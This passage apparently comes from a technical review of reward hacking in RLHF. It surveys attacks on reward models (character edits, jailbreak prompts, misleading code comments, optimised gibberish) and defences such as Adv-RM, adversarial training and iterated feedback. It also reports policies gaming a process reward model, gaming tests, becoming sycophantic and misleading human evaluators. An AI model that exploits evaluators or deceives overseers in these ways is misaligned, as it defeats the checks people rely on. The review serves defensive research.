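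The results are strangest for small r, which means little trust in the proxy. The best policy should then stay close to the reference policy and earn about the same true reward. But at r = 0.1, the trained policies did far worse than the reference policy in all four environments, even though training started from it in three of them. These failures again suggest problems with optimisation or estimation more than excessive caution.

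ORPO has a similar difficulty. When Liu and colleagues set its coefficient by the formula λ = σ√(1 − r²), its true reward on the tomato task was below 1 at every r. The 9.10 in the earlier table came from a different coefficient.

They chose r for their main results by the worst-case reward it produced, which does not require knowing the true reward. But the worst-case reward does not measure how much time a policy spends in states that the reference policy never visited. On the tomato task, r = 0.2 had a better worst case than the chosen 0.4 (−0.72 against −1.37), but its policy spent about 200 times as much time in such states.

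A developer with some trusted ratings could estimate r directly, as Liu and colleagues propose, but this takes a fair amount of data. If 100 rated responses show a correlation of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.82. That interval includes 0.71, where the gain is zero in the worked example above, so the developer could not tell whether the policy is safe. With 1,000 ratings, the interval narrows to between 0.72 and 0.78, which excludes 0.71 and would settle the question.

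### States the reference policy never visits

Correlation under the reference policy does not constrain the reward in states that policy never visits, so the adversary can make the reward there arbitrarily low. The guarantee therefore holds only for policies that never enter such states. Liu and colleagues leave these states out of their worst-case figures and report separately how much time each policy spends in them. In the traffic simulation, they found that the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time in these states and the max-min policy spent none.

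Detecting unvisited states is unreliable. In large environments, Liu and colleagues count a state as unvisited when the discriminator's output goes to infinity. This never happened in the pandemic and insulin simulations, but they acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed rare states.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the guarantee formally covers all texts, but it may be useless in practice. A policy that returned Kwa and colleagues' sequence 1% of the time would have a chi-squared divergence from Llama of around e^1,330. An estimate based on ordinary samples from the reference policy would never reveal the problem, because the sequence would not appear in them.

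The reference policy's coverage also limits what a distance penalty can achieve. If good responses are rare under the reference policy, the penalty discourages them as strongly as overrated ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore uses a different sign that the reward is reliable, which is flatness, meaning that small changes to the policy's weights barely change the objective. It links flatness to the reward model's accuracy and penalises large gradients to keep training in flat regions. Policies trained this way won more comparisons judged by GPT than policies trained with a KL penalty. Periodically resetting the reference policy to the current policy also led to flatter regions where the reward was more accurate, although it lets the policy drift much further from where it started.

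## What counts as an adversarial input to a reward model

Ordinary samples from a reference policy rarely contain a reward model's worst errors, so researchers search for inputs that cause them. They call these inputs adversarial examples, a term from image recognition. Goodfellow, who coined the term, defines it by purpose in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), as an input that somebody designed to make a model err. Such an input can look strange or normal. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), agree that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it. For reward models, people usually apply the term only to inputs that do make the model err, and the searcher is often an algorithm with no purpose of its own.

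### Why a second judge is needed

Most research on images nevertheless sticks to small changes. Goodfellow explains that altered images don't come with labels, and paying people to label each one is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies. He would rather test models on every possible image, if there were a way to label them all.

Bukharin and colleagues define an attack on a reward model as successful when a worse response scores higher than a better one to the same prompt. Something other than the reward model has to establish which response is worse.

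Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use a benchmark's labels to determine which of two responses is better. They edit the rejected response, and the attack succeeds if the edited text outscores the chosen response. This assumes that the edits did not improve the text, which is a safe assumption for scrambled letters but less safe for well-chosen synonyms. *RubricArmor* (2026), which studies rewards based on a checklist of criteria, counts an attack only if a response meets every criterion and an independent judge model confirms that it has a serious defect. In mathematics, a program can act as the judge by comparing the final answer with the known one.

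Including edits that change the right answer can inflate an attack's results considerably. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that return a decision, such as yes or no, instead of a score. They reviewed 7,802 candidate edits and discarded 28%, keeping only those that left the right answer unchanged.

### When the judge is wrong too

Suppose a search produces 1,000 high-scoring responses, of which 100 are actually bad. A judge that recognises 90% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones will confirm 135 responses as attacks, but 45 of them will be good. The problem gets worse if the search also optimises for the judge's disapproval. It then finds both responses that the reward model overrates and responses that the judge underrates, and we can't tell them apart from the disagreement alone.

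If a response fools both the reward model and the judge used to check it, the attack goes unrecorded and the reward model looks more robust than it is. A larger search for attacks cannot correct this. Human judges don't remove the problem either. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators on question-answering and programming tasks, where the researchers could check correctness automatically. One of its measures is how often evaluators accept a wrong answer.

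Goodfellow defines errors against a standard of correct behaviour, which human perception only approximates. Researchers can apply that standard directly to a sum or a program with good tests. For an essay, a successful attack means that the reward model disagrees with a judge the researchers trust more, so the result is only as reliable as that judge.

### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs

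An input is adversarial if the reward model scores it too high, whether or not it resembles the training data. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave random text an average score of about −3, reference answers about +17, and nonsense found by optimisation more than +33. Being unlike the training data is therefore not enough to earn a high score. A fluent answer with too many lists may closely resemble the training data and still be overrated. A detector of unfamiliar text would wrongly flag the random text as adversarial and miss the overrated answer.

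### Where adversarial inputs come from

An outsider may edit text to raise its score, for instance when a reward model ranks submissions. The outsider needs to succeed only once, because they can submit the successful text repeatedly. How freely they can write depends on who else will read the text. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers whose changes must be undetectable, those who must preserve the content, those who need only avoid suspicion, and those who can submit anything.

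A policy in training is closest to the last of these, since nobody reads most of its responses and often only a KL penalty restrains it. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the policy can find the reward model's errors without intending to. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Under Attack* with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Rewording solutions changed one model's scores by about 0.01 on average, and a search for token sequences to insert before flawed solutions failed to raise its scores on new problems. But a policy trained against the same model reached the maximum reward of 1.0 within 100 steps, with an accuracy of 0%.

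The policy had learned to write an opening remark with no mathematics in it. The reward model scored a solution by its worst step, so a response with no real steps had nothing to lower its score. The policy could leave out the solution entirely, unlike the search, which could only add text to a flawed one. The policy was also a small model working on competition problems, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them correctly.

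Best-of-n selection can only return responses sampled from the reference policy. If one response in 10,000 exploits an error in the reward model, best-of-16 has a 0.16% chance of sampling at least one such response, and best-of-1,000 has a 9.5% chance. Reinforcement learning can make the same response common, because each time the response earns a high reward, the policy becomes more likely to produce it again.

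A policy can exploit a reward model's errors in training without being over-optimised, because over-optimisation describes averages over the whole policy, while an adversarial example is a single input. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses exploit an error and lose 5 points of gold reward, while the rest gain 0.2. Average gold reward still rises by about 0.15, so the policy is not over-optimised.

Over-optimisation can also occur when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. For example, suppose a safe answer has a gold reward of 0, and a risky approach produces answers worth 1 or −10 with equal probability. If the proxy scores for these answers are 0, 10 and −1 respectively, the ranking is perfect. But switching from the safe answer to the risky approach raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 4.5 and lowers the average gold reward from 0 to −4.5. Searching for misranked pairs would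 not reveal this error, which is in the size of the gaps between scores.

### Success rates, edits and search budgets

An attack's success rate is the share of starting texts for which it succeeds. Researchers start from cases that the model gets right so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. Tamber and colleagues used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 on which every model they tested scored the chosen response above all three rejected ones. For each rejected response, their search ran for up to 512 steps and scored up to 256 edited versions at each step.

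The search budget matters because a rare weakness becomes easy to find with enough attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,000 against one reward model and 1/10,000 against another. With 100 attempts, the success rates are 9.5% and 1%, so the second model looks safe. With 100,000 attempts, both are practically 100%. The number of attempts or edits needed still distinguishes the models, so it is worth reporting alongside the success rate.

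Tamber and colleagues measured how the search budget affects attacks on retrievers, models that score passages for a search engine. With a smaller budget, simple edits to characters and words succeeded 72% of the time against an ordinary retriever and 9% of the time against one trained to resist such edits. With 16 times as many candidates, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78%. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in their decision models, where a single proposed edit changed 13.1% of correct decisions and an adaptive search changed 43.2%.

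A useful test should try roughly as many responses as the reward model will score during optimisation. In Tamber and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the reward model scored roughly 330,000 responses. These were spread over many prompts, but a policy that learns a trick on one prompt can use it on others.

Attacks also differ in how much access they need. Some use the reward model's weights to calculate which edits will raise the score most, and others need only the scores. The table shows success rates against three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open family of reward models, with the average number of edits in brackets. The averages count a failed attack as 512 edits.

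| Size | Simple edits to characters and words | Token changes guided by the weights | Plausible word replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86% (198) | 86% (230) | 95% (111) |
| 3 billion | 57% (347) | 68% (308) | 90% (180) |
| 8 billion | 84% (215) | 88% (166) | 94% (118) |

The plausible replacements were the most effective attack at every model size and did not use the weights, so keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. Larger models were not more robust to these attacks, whereas Gao found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. However, the two experiments measure different things, and a policy rarely searches as thoroughly around one response as these attacks do.

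Robustness measured against any particular attack is an upper limit, because a better attack may exist. Goodfellow warns of defences that only hide useful gradients, which an attacker computes through the model's weights to guide the attack. These defences stop that kind of attack but leave the errors in place for other attacks to find. It also matters whether the developer or the attacker moves first. A developer who knows the attack can train the reward model on it, but a policy always moves second, because it adapts to a finished reward model.

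### reWordBench

Many reward models fail even without a search for inputs that break them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 fixed transformations to the comparisons in RewardBench. Each transformation should preserve the meaning of each text, or at least the ranking of the two responses. For example, putting quotation marks around both responses makes them slightly uglier but should not change which is better.

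Nine of the transformations follow templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Ten imitate natural noise, including paraphrases, typos and errors from speech recognition. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. The researchers tested ten leading models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven output a score, and three are language models that pick the better response. The table gives average accuracy across the ten models for eight of the transformations, calculated from the published results.

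| Transformation | Average before | Average after | Lowest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around each text | 88% | 88% | 74% |
| Chosen response placed before the prompt, to be ignored | 88% | 71% | 44% |
| Prompt in a simple letter cipher | 88% | 66% | 28% |
| Keyboard typos | 87% | 83% | 66% |
| Code compressed without changing its function | 91% | 86% | 62% |
| Misleading comments in code | 91% | 32% | 10% |
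| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 89% | 79% | 53% |
| One of four jailbreak prompts | 89% | 71% | 8% |

Paraphrasing typically lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points. Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, a change readers cannot see, typically left accuracy between 51% and 63%.

The misleading comments labelled correct code as bad and faulty code as good. When both programs had the "bad" comment, average accuracy fell by only 2 points, so the false contrast between the comments caused the larger drop. The mathematics result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. All its correct mathematics solutions present the final answer in one format and all its wrong ones in another, so a model can get pairs right by recognising the format.

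Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original data lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Some of the losses may come from flaws in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases and speech errors can change a text's meaning. In the paper's example of a second cipher, the letters move two places but the instructions specify thirteen. However, a fall in accuracy understates how often rankings change, because it measures only the net effect. One model's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended meaningless phrases to every text, whereas a robust model's rankings would not have changed.

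### Equal scores for paraphrases

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every response in a dataset of rated answers. They then trained a reward model to minimise the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where s is the rating of response y, y′ is its paraphrase, and α, usually 10, sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the scores accurate, and the second penalises any difference between a response and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained on the first term alone.

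| Category | Original, standard | Original, with paraphrase term | Transformed, standard | Transformed, with paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase term roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to transformed data on difficult chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original data. On safety, the model became less accurate on both the original and the transformed data, so the smaller drop is not an improvement. The other three categories did improve, with accuracy on transformed data rising by 3 to 4 points. Using the paraphrases only as extra training examples gave smaller gains.

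Oddly, the paraphrase term barely reduced the loss on paraphrases of difficult chat, from 6.6 points to 6.4, but it reduced the loss under the other transformations from 17.1 points to 8.9. This suggests that the term does more to make the scores less sensitive to changes in general than to teach the model to recognise equal meaning.

An AI judge also preferred the more robust model's results to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons, in tests of best-of-64 selection and of fine-tuning on best-of-64 winners. The judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases, so its judgments may have favoured the method. When the researchers kept only pairs of responses of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings, with 100 to 250 comparisons in each.

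None of this tests the model against an adversary that adapts. Paraphrases are not chosen to raise the score, and Tamber and colleagues found that training on them gives little protection against edits made for that purpose.

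## Training reward models on adversarial examples

Adversarial training finds a reward model's errors and trains the model on them. The developer looks for responses that the reward model overrates, pairs each one with a better response to the same prompt, labels the overrated response as the worse of the two, and retrains the model. The retrained model has errors of its own, so the developer repeats the process until the search finds nothing new or the budget runs out.

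Retraining doesn't require a new method, because the logistic loss is steepest on misranked pairs. Its gradient with respect to the score difference is about 20 times as large for a pair that the reward model misranks by 3 points as for one that it ranks correctly by 3 points, so a thousand adversarial pairs can affect the model even in a much larger dataset.

Adversarial examples are hard to find because someone or something other than the reward model has to establish that the response is bad. Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea of searching for disagreements between reward models and people to a 2016 proposal, which its authors never implemented and which would need expensive human judgements in every round. Labelling mistakes also do harm, because a good response wrongly labelled as the loser affects training as strongly as a correctly labelled one and trains away a correct judgement.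 The methods below differ mainly in how they get the label without human judgements.

### Two reward models that disagree

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, gets the label from a second reward model. It trains an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low. With both models' scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the policy's reward is

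r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), provided that r₁(x, y) > T(x),

where r₁ is the target, r₂ is the second model, and T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to prompt x. Below that threshold, the policy earns r₁ minus a large constant, which is always worse.

The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 1, the search could settle on responses that both models score highly, but by different amounts. Suppose the two models give one response scores of 6 and 3, and another response scores of 1 and −1.5. With λ = 1, the first response earns more (3 against 2.5), although neither model gives it a bad score. With λ = 10, the first response earns −24 and the second earns 16.

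A filter then keeps only the responses that pass the threshold and whose r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each remaining response becomes the rejected response in a preference pair. The preferred response comes from the starting policy and scores above that policy's average but below the adversarial response. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

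A gold-reward experiment tested each part of the search. A response counted as a success only if the target scored it above average and the gold reward scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time on the training prompts. It succeeded 73% of the time without the filter and 16% of the time with equal weights on the two models. Without the threshold it never succeeded, presumably because the policy could then get a very large reward by writing text that both models scored low.

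The search relies on the correlation described earlier: disagreement between reward models tracks poor quality in responses like these, though not in ordinary ones.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people judged 50 pairs for each attack method, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the judges agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse response.

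| Reward model | Over-optimised policy, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The over-optimised policy was an ordinary one that the researchers had trained for three times the optimal time. It fooled the reward models much less often, because many of its responses were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary over-optimisation is therefore a poor source of adversarial examples, since most of the labels would be wrong.

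Llama 405B, used as a judge, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. The researchers suspect that the examples also fool AI judges. A developer who relied on Llama 405B's judgments would have discarded most of the useful examples.

Each model had a different weakness. The smallest gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the mid-sized one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other at all. Developers therefore can't rely on adversarial examples made for another reward model to fix a new one.

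### What two rounds of Adv-RM bought

With real preference data, a policy trained against the Adv-RM reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. Three AI evaluators judged this, including the 70-billion-parameter reward model from the table. In the gold-reward experiment, Adv-RM only slightly raised the highest gold reward that a policy reached. It mostly delayed the decline in gold reward, which is very useful to a developer who can't see the gold reward and doesn't know when to stop training.

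Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It improved from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning, but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary chat. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose each model's checkpoint, so these figures slightly overstate the accuracy of both models, and the difference between them is too small to mean much.

Two adversarial rounds tripled the total computation, from 224 GPU-hours for ordinary training of a reward model and a policy to 672. Each round added 192 GPU-hours for the adversarial policy and 32 for the new reward model.

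Policies performed best when the reward model was trained on about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more lowered their final performance. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to the adversarial examples because they are too similar.

### Edits that should never raise a score

Tamber and colleagues avoid the second reward model by making examples whose label is known in advance. Scrambling a few letters of a response, or inserting an unrelated sentence, should not make it better. They therefore add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss,

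w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²,

where w sets its strength. If an edit raises a score from 1.0 to 1.3, the penalty is 0.09w, and if it lowers the score, the penalty is zero. The paraphrase term tested with reWordBench, by contrast, penalises differences in both directions.

They compared five kinds of training:

- simple edits, which insert, delete or swap characters and words at random
- guided token changes, which use the network's gradients to choose a replacement likely to raise the score
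- embedding shifts, which follow Mądry's recipe for images and move the vectors that represent the text a short distance in the direction that raises the loss
- inserted sentences
- paraphrases, which should keep the same score.

A combined version uses all of these except paraphrases. It applies one randomly chosen kind of edit to each response, which reduces compute, and applies the embedding shift throughout. Each training example contains a single edit, while the test attacks make up to 512 successive edits.

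The table gives results for reward models with 3 billion parameters at a medium training strength. The first three columns give success rates and, in brackets, the average number of edits, measured as in the attacks on Skywork-Reward-V2. An inserted sentence counts as a success if it raises the score of a good response by any amount.

| Training | Simple edits | Guided token changes | Plausible word replacements | Inserted sentence |
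|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.79% |
| Guided token changes | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding shifts | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% |

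The combined model is the most robust overall, but persistent attackers still beat it most of the time. Plausible word replacements, which none of the models had trained on, succeed against it 97% of the time, though they need 83 edits instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues say that no method is perfectly robust against any attack.

The weight given to adversarial training matters at least as much as the mix of methods. With a weight 32 times as large, training on guided token changes alone cut the success rate of simple edits to 30%, guided changes to 42% and plausible replacements to 90%. All three rates are lower than the combined model's in the table. The paper doesn't report how a combined model trained with a larger weight does against these attacks, so its case for combining methods is less certain than the table suggests.

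### Accuracy and trained policies

Robustness cost these reward models little on ordinary comparisons. RewardBench 2 covers several skills, and PPE is a set of human preferences.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, ordinary | 65.3% | 61.3% |
| 3 billion, combined, medium strength | 65.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 billion, combined, high strength | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 70.3% | 63.4% |
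| 8 billion, combined, medium strength | 71.4% | 64.2% |
| 8 billion, combined, high strength | 70.3% | 63.9% |

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against the larger reward models and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers to 1,774 prompts. The policy trained with the medium-strength combined model won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%. With a stronger KL penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant. The policy trained with the high-strength reward model did about as well, even though that reward model was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one on the two benchmarks, so the policy's improvement did not depend on better benchmark accuracy.

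Policies trained on the robust models also stayed closer to the reference policy. The researchers took the two results together as a sign of less reward hacking, which is plausible but indirect. They had no gold reward to track, and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had not fallen below its starting point, since it beat the original model by 55.5% to 39.2%. The experiment shows a modest improvement under normal training, but not what happens when optimisation continues long enough to harm the policy.

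### Answers to the wrong question

Responses written for other prompts can also be labeled without new annotation. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mixes them into the training data and applies three rules. If both responses in a pair were written for the prompt, the original label stands. If only one was, that one is preferred. If neither was, the pair is labeled a tie.

The argument behind this is causal. A preference may depend on how well a response answers the prompt, or on features unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary training data can't separate the two, because both responses in a pair always address the prompt. If a question about tax is instead paired with two answers about cooking, one long and one short, the label is a tie, so a model that always prefers the longer answer gets the pair wrong.

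This training raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained by DPO with the new reward model scored 8.31 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 7.27 for a policy trained with the ordinary one. The new reward model also raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 33.5% to 52.5%.

The paper also offers a proof that the augmented data remove any influence of the irrelevant features, but the new pairs only make shortcuts harder to learn. A network could still fit every pair by checking the topic first and counting words only when both responses are on topic. It would score the tax answer above the cooking answer, give two cooking answers the same score, and still score the longer of two tax answers higher.

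Mismatched responses are not really adversarial examples. When Bukharin and colleagues tried them as attacks, they never succeeded, because the reward model already gave low scores to off-topic responses, such as a cooking answer to a tax question. RRM still did well against Adv-RM in their experiments with trained policies, though training with Adv-RM was much more stable. The two methods can be used together, since RRM discourages shortcuts in general and Adv-RM corrects specific errors.

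### The reward model as its own adversary

REFORM, a method that Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe, gets its label from the policy that writes the response. The researchers train one policy on the preference data and another on the same data with every label flipped. The first should write good responses and the second bad ones. The reward model then steers the writing word by word. At each step, the flipped policy proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the method picks the one that maximises

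r(text so far) + α · ln π(token),

where α controls how much fluency counts. The result should be a bad response with a high score. For the opposite error, the ordinary policy proposes the tokens and the reward model steers towards low scores, which yields good responses that the model underrates.

They do this for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, since earlier work suggested that these influence the reward model most. They add a variant to the training data only if it reverses the ranking. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Their version of RRM used 340,296 pairs, eight times the original number.

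The robustness test used responses that a language model had edited by making them more verbose or by capitalizing, repeating, or misspelling harmful words. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than ordinary training or RRM, although it did slightly worse on capitals. In the published version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average robustness gain of 35% to 45%. REFORM did not train on these edits as such, but one example its search found was full of misspellings and stray capitals, so the edits were not entirely new to the reward model.

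On unedited comparisons, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three pairs and nine pairs. Retraining from scratch was necessary, because when Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the finished BeaverTails model on only the new examples, its accuracy dropped to 51.5%, barely above chance.

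REFORM was better than simpler searches at finding good responses that the reward model underrates, but no better at finding bad responses that it overrates, which are the errors that matter most for policy training. Letting the policy propose ten tokens instead of five found more of these overrated responses but made the text less readable. REFORM is therefore at least as well suited to uses such as ranking content that people may have altered as it is to RLHF. In the paper's own tests, policies trained with REFORM were as fluent as before and slightly less harmful.

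### Editing the last layer

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edit the reward model's last layer without retraining the model. They start from pairs in which a flawed response copies the length and structure of a good one, and keep the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. The model's score is w · h, where w is the last layer's weight vector and h is the final hidden state. For each kind of flaw, they average the difference in h between the flawed and good responses to get a direction. They then subtract from w its component along those directions, multiplied by a constant α.

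Suppose w = (2, 1) and the flaw lies along the first axis. With α = 1, the new vector is (0, 1), so the flaw no longer affects the reward. With α = 1.25, it is (−0.5, 1), so the flaw lowers the reward. The chosen α was between 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight reward models in the study, so the edited models penalise features they used to reward, even in good answers.

The test used a new benchmark of 1,203 pairs. About two thirds of the pairs were on law, policy and compliance, and the flaws included invented authorities and missing caveats. Fewer than 160 pairs were available for finding the directions. On the flaws that the edit targeted, the paper reports average gains of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 over fine-tuning on the same examples, but its results for the individual models average 24.0 and 16.6. On flaws that the edit did not target, the average change was about 1 point;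 five models improved and three got worse.

The paper also reports a gain of 2.4 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, which suggests some transfer to other domains, but this wasn't an independent test because Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench into account when they chose α. They also did not train any policies with the edited models, and a policy might find features to exploit outside the edited directions. The method is attractive because it is fast. A developer who discovers a new trick and can write a few dozen examples of it can patch the reward model the same day.

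### Does a model learn only the attacks it was shown?

The main objection to adversarial training is that it removes only the errors the search found. Suppose a reward model has three weaknesses, which a random attempt hits with probability 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. An attacker needs about 90 attempts on average to hit one. After the developer fixes the most common weakness, the attacker needs about 900, and after the second fix, 10,000. Each round takes effort and delays exploitation, but a policy that trains for long enough still finds a remaining weakness. If so, we would expect results like two to three times as many training steps before a decline, and more edits before an attack succeeds.

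Adv-RM's own test provides little evidence about the objection, because it used the same search that had produced the training examples. That search found no adversarial examples after two rounds, but the study did not attack the final model with a different search or a different second reward model.

Experiments by Tamber and colleagues partly support the objection. Robustness does transfer between attacks that edit words. Simple edits succeeded 30% of the time against a reward model strongly trained on guided token changes, the same rate as after strong training on simple edits. Robustness carried over much less to plausible replacements.

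Robustness transferred poorly between word-level edits and inserted text. In rerankers, which sort search results, training on word-level edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21% to 23%. Training on insertions cut that rate to 0.2% but made the rerankers slightly easier to fool with word-level edits. In reward models, however, training on insertions raised the number of word-level edits needed to fool them from 98 to 163. Training on word-level edits had little room to improve reward models' robustness to inserted sentences, which rarely fooled them even before training.

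In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM on errors that look nothing like gibberish. They measured how often policies gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long the policies' summaries were, and how often the policies gamed the tests on programming tasks. The group also trained its own adversarial policy and used the responses to retrain the reward model and to train a separate detector, which reads the reward model's hidden states and cuts the reward of suspicious responses. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

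| Training | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Gaming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on their examples | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM does better than a KL penalty or an ensemble here, but only by a few points on sycophancy and gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to its search for disagreement between two reward models, which misses any bias that both learned from the same training data. Bukharin and colleagues note the same limitation. Adv-RM would have missed the lists in Eisenstein's dialogue experiment for this reason, however many rounds it ran.

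Retraining on better-chosen examples helped a little, but the detector helped much more, even though both learned from the same adversarial policy. This suggests that retraining itself has limits, as does the search for examples. The detector's inventors made this comparison and ran the competing methods themselves. They also checked the detector's good examples against task-specific measures of truth, which a developer may not have.

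Their other finding is evidence against the strong form of the objection. An adversarial policy rewarded only for gaming programming tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic, and a detector trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress the others. Some weaknesses apparently share features inside the reward model, so fixing one can also reduce others that nobody has found yet.

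## Collecting new feedback as the policy changes

Developers can correct a reward model as training goes on by collecting new judgements of the policy's responses. Adversarial training searches for the reward model's errors before the policy can exploit them, whereas this approach corrects errors that the policy exposes during training. The reward model then has to be accurate only on the responses that the current policy produces. The approach is called iterated RLHF when it is done in separate rounds, and online reward learning when labelling and training happen at the same time.

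### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. People, or a judge that stands in for them, pick the better response in each pair.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the new comparisons, with or without the old ones.
4. The policy trains against that reward model for a limited time, and the next round begins.

The loop can correct an exploit only if the exploit appears among the labelled responses. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 responses. An exploit that occurs in one response in 1,000 has an 86% chance of appearing in that sample, and one that occurs in one response in 10,000 has an 18% chance. A rare exploit adds little to the policy's average reward, and if training makes it common, the next round of labelling will probably include it.

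The developer has to decide how long to train between rounds, which responses to label, whether to keep old comparisons, and where the policy should start each time. Longer training between rounds requires fewer labels but takes the policy further from the responses that people have judged. The earlier bound on what a given amount of data can achieve doesn't apply directly here, because it assumes that annotators choose pairs without knowing which responses are good, whereas the responses from an improved policy are already better than average.

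### Early experiments in games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran this loop continuously for simulated robots and Atari games. People compared one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour while the reward model and the agent kept training. The labelling rate fell in inverse proportion to the training time so far, so an agent received as many labels between its first and second million steps as between its second and fourth million.

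They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved strangely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. A program labelled the clips according to the true reward, and both versions used about 5,500 labels per Atari run, so the difference came from when the labels were collected.

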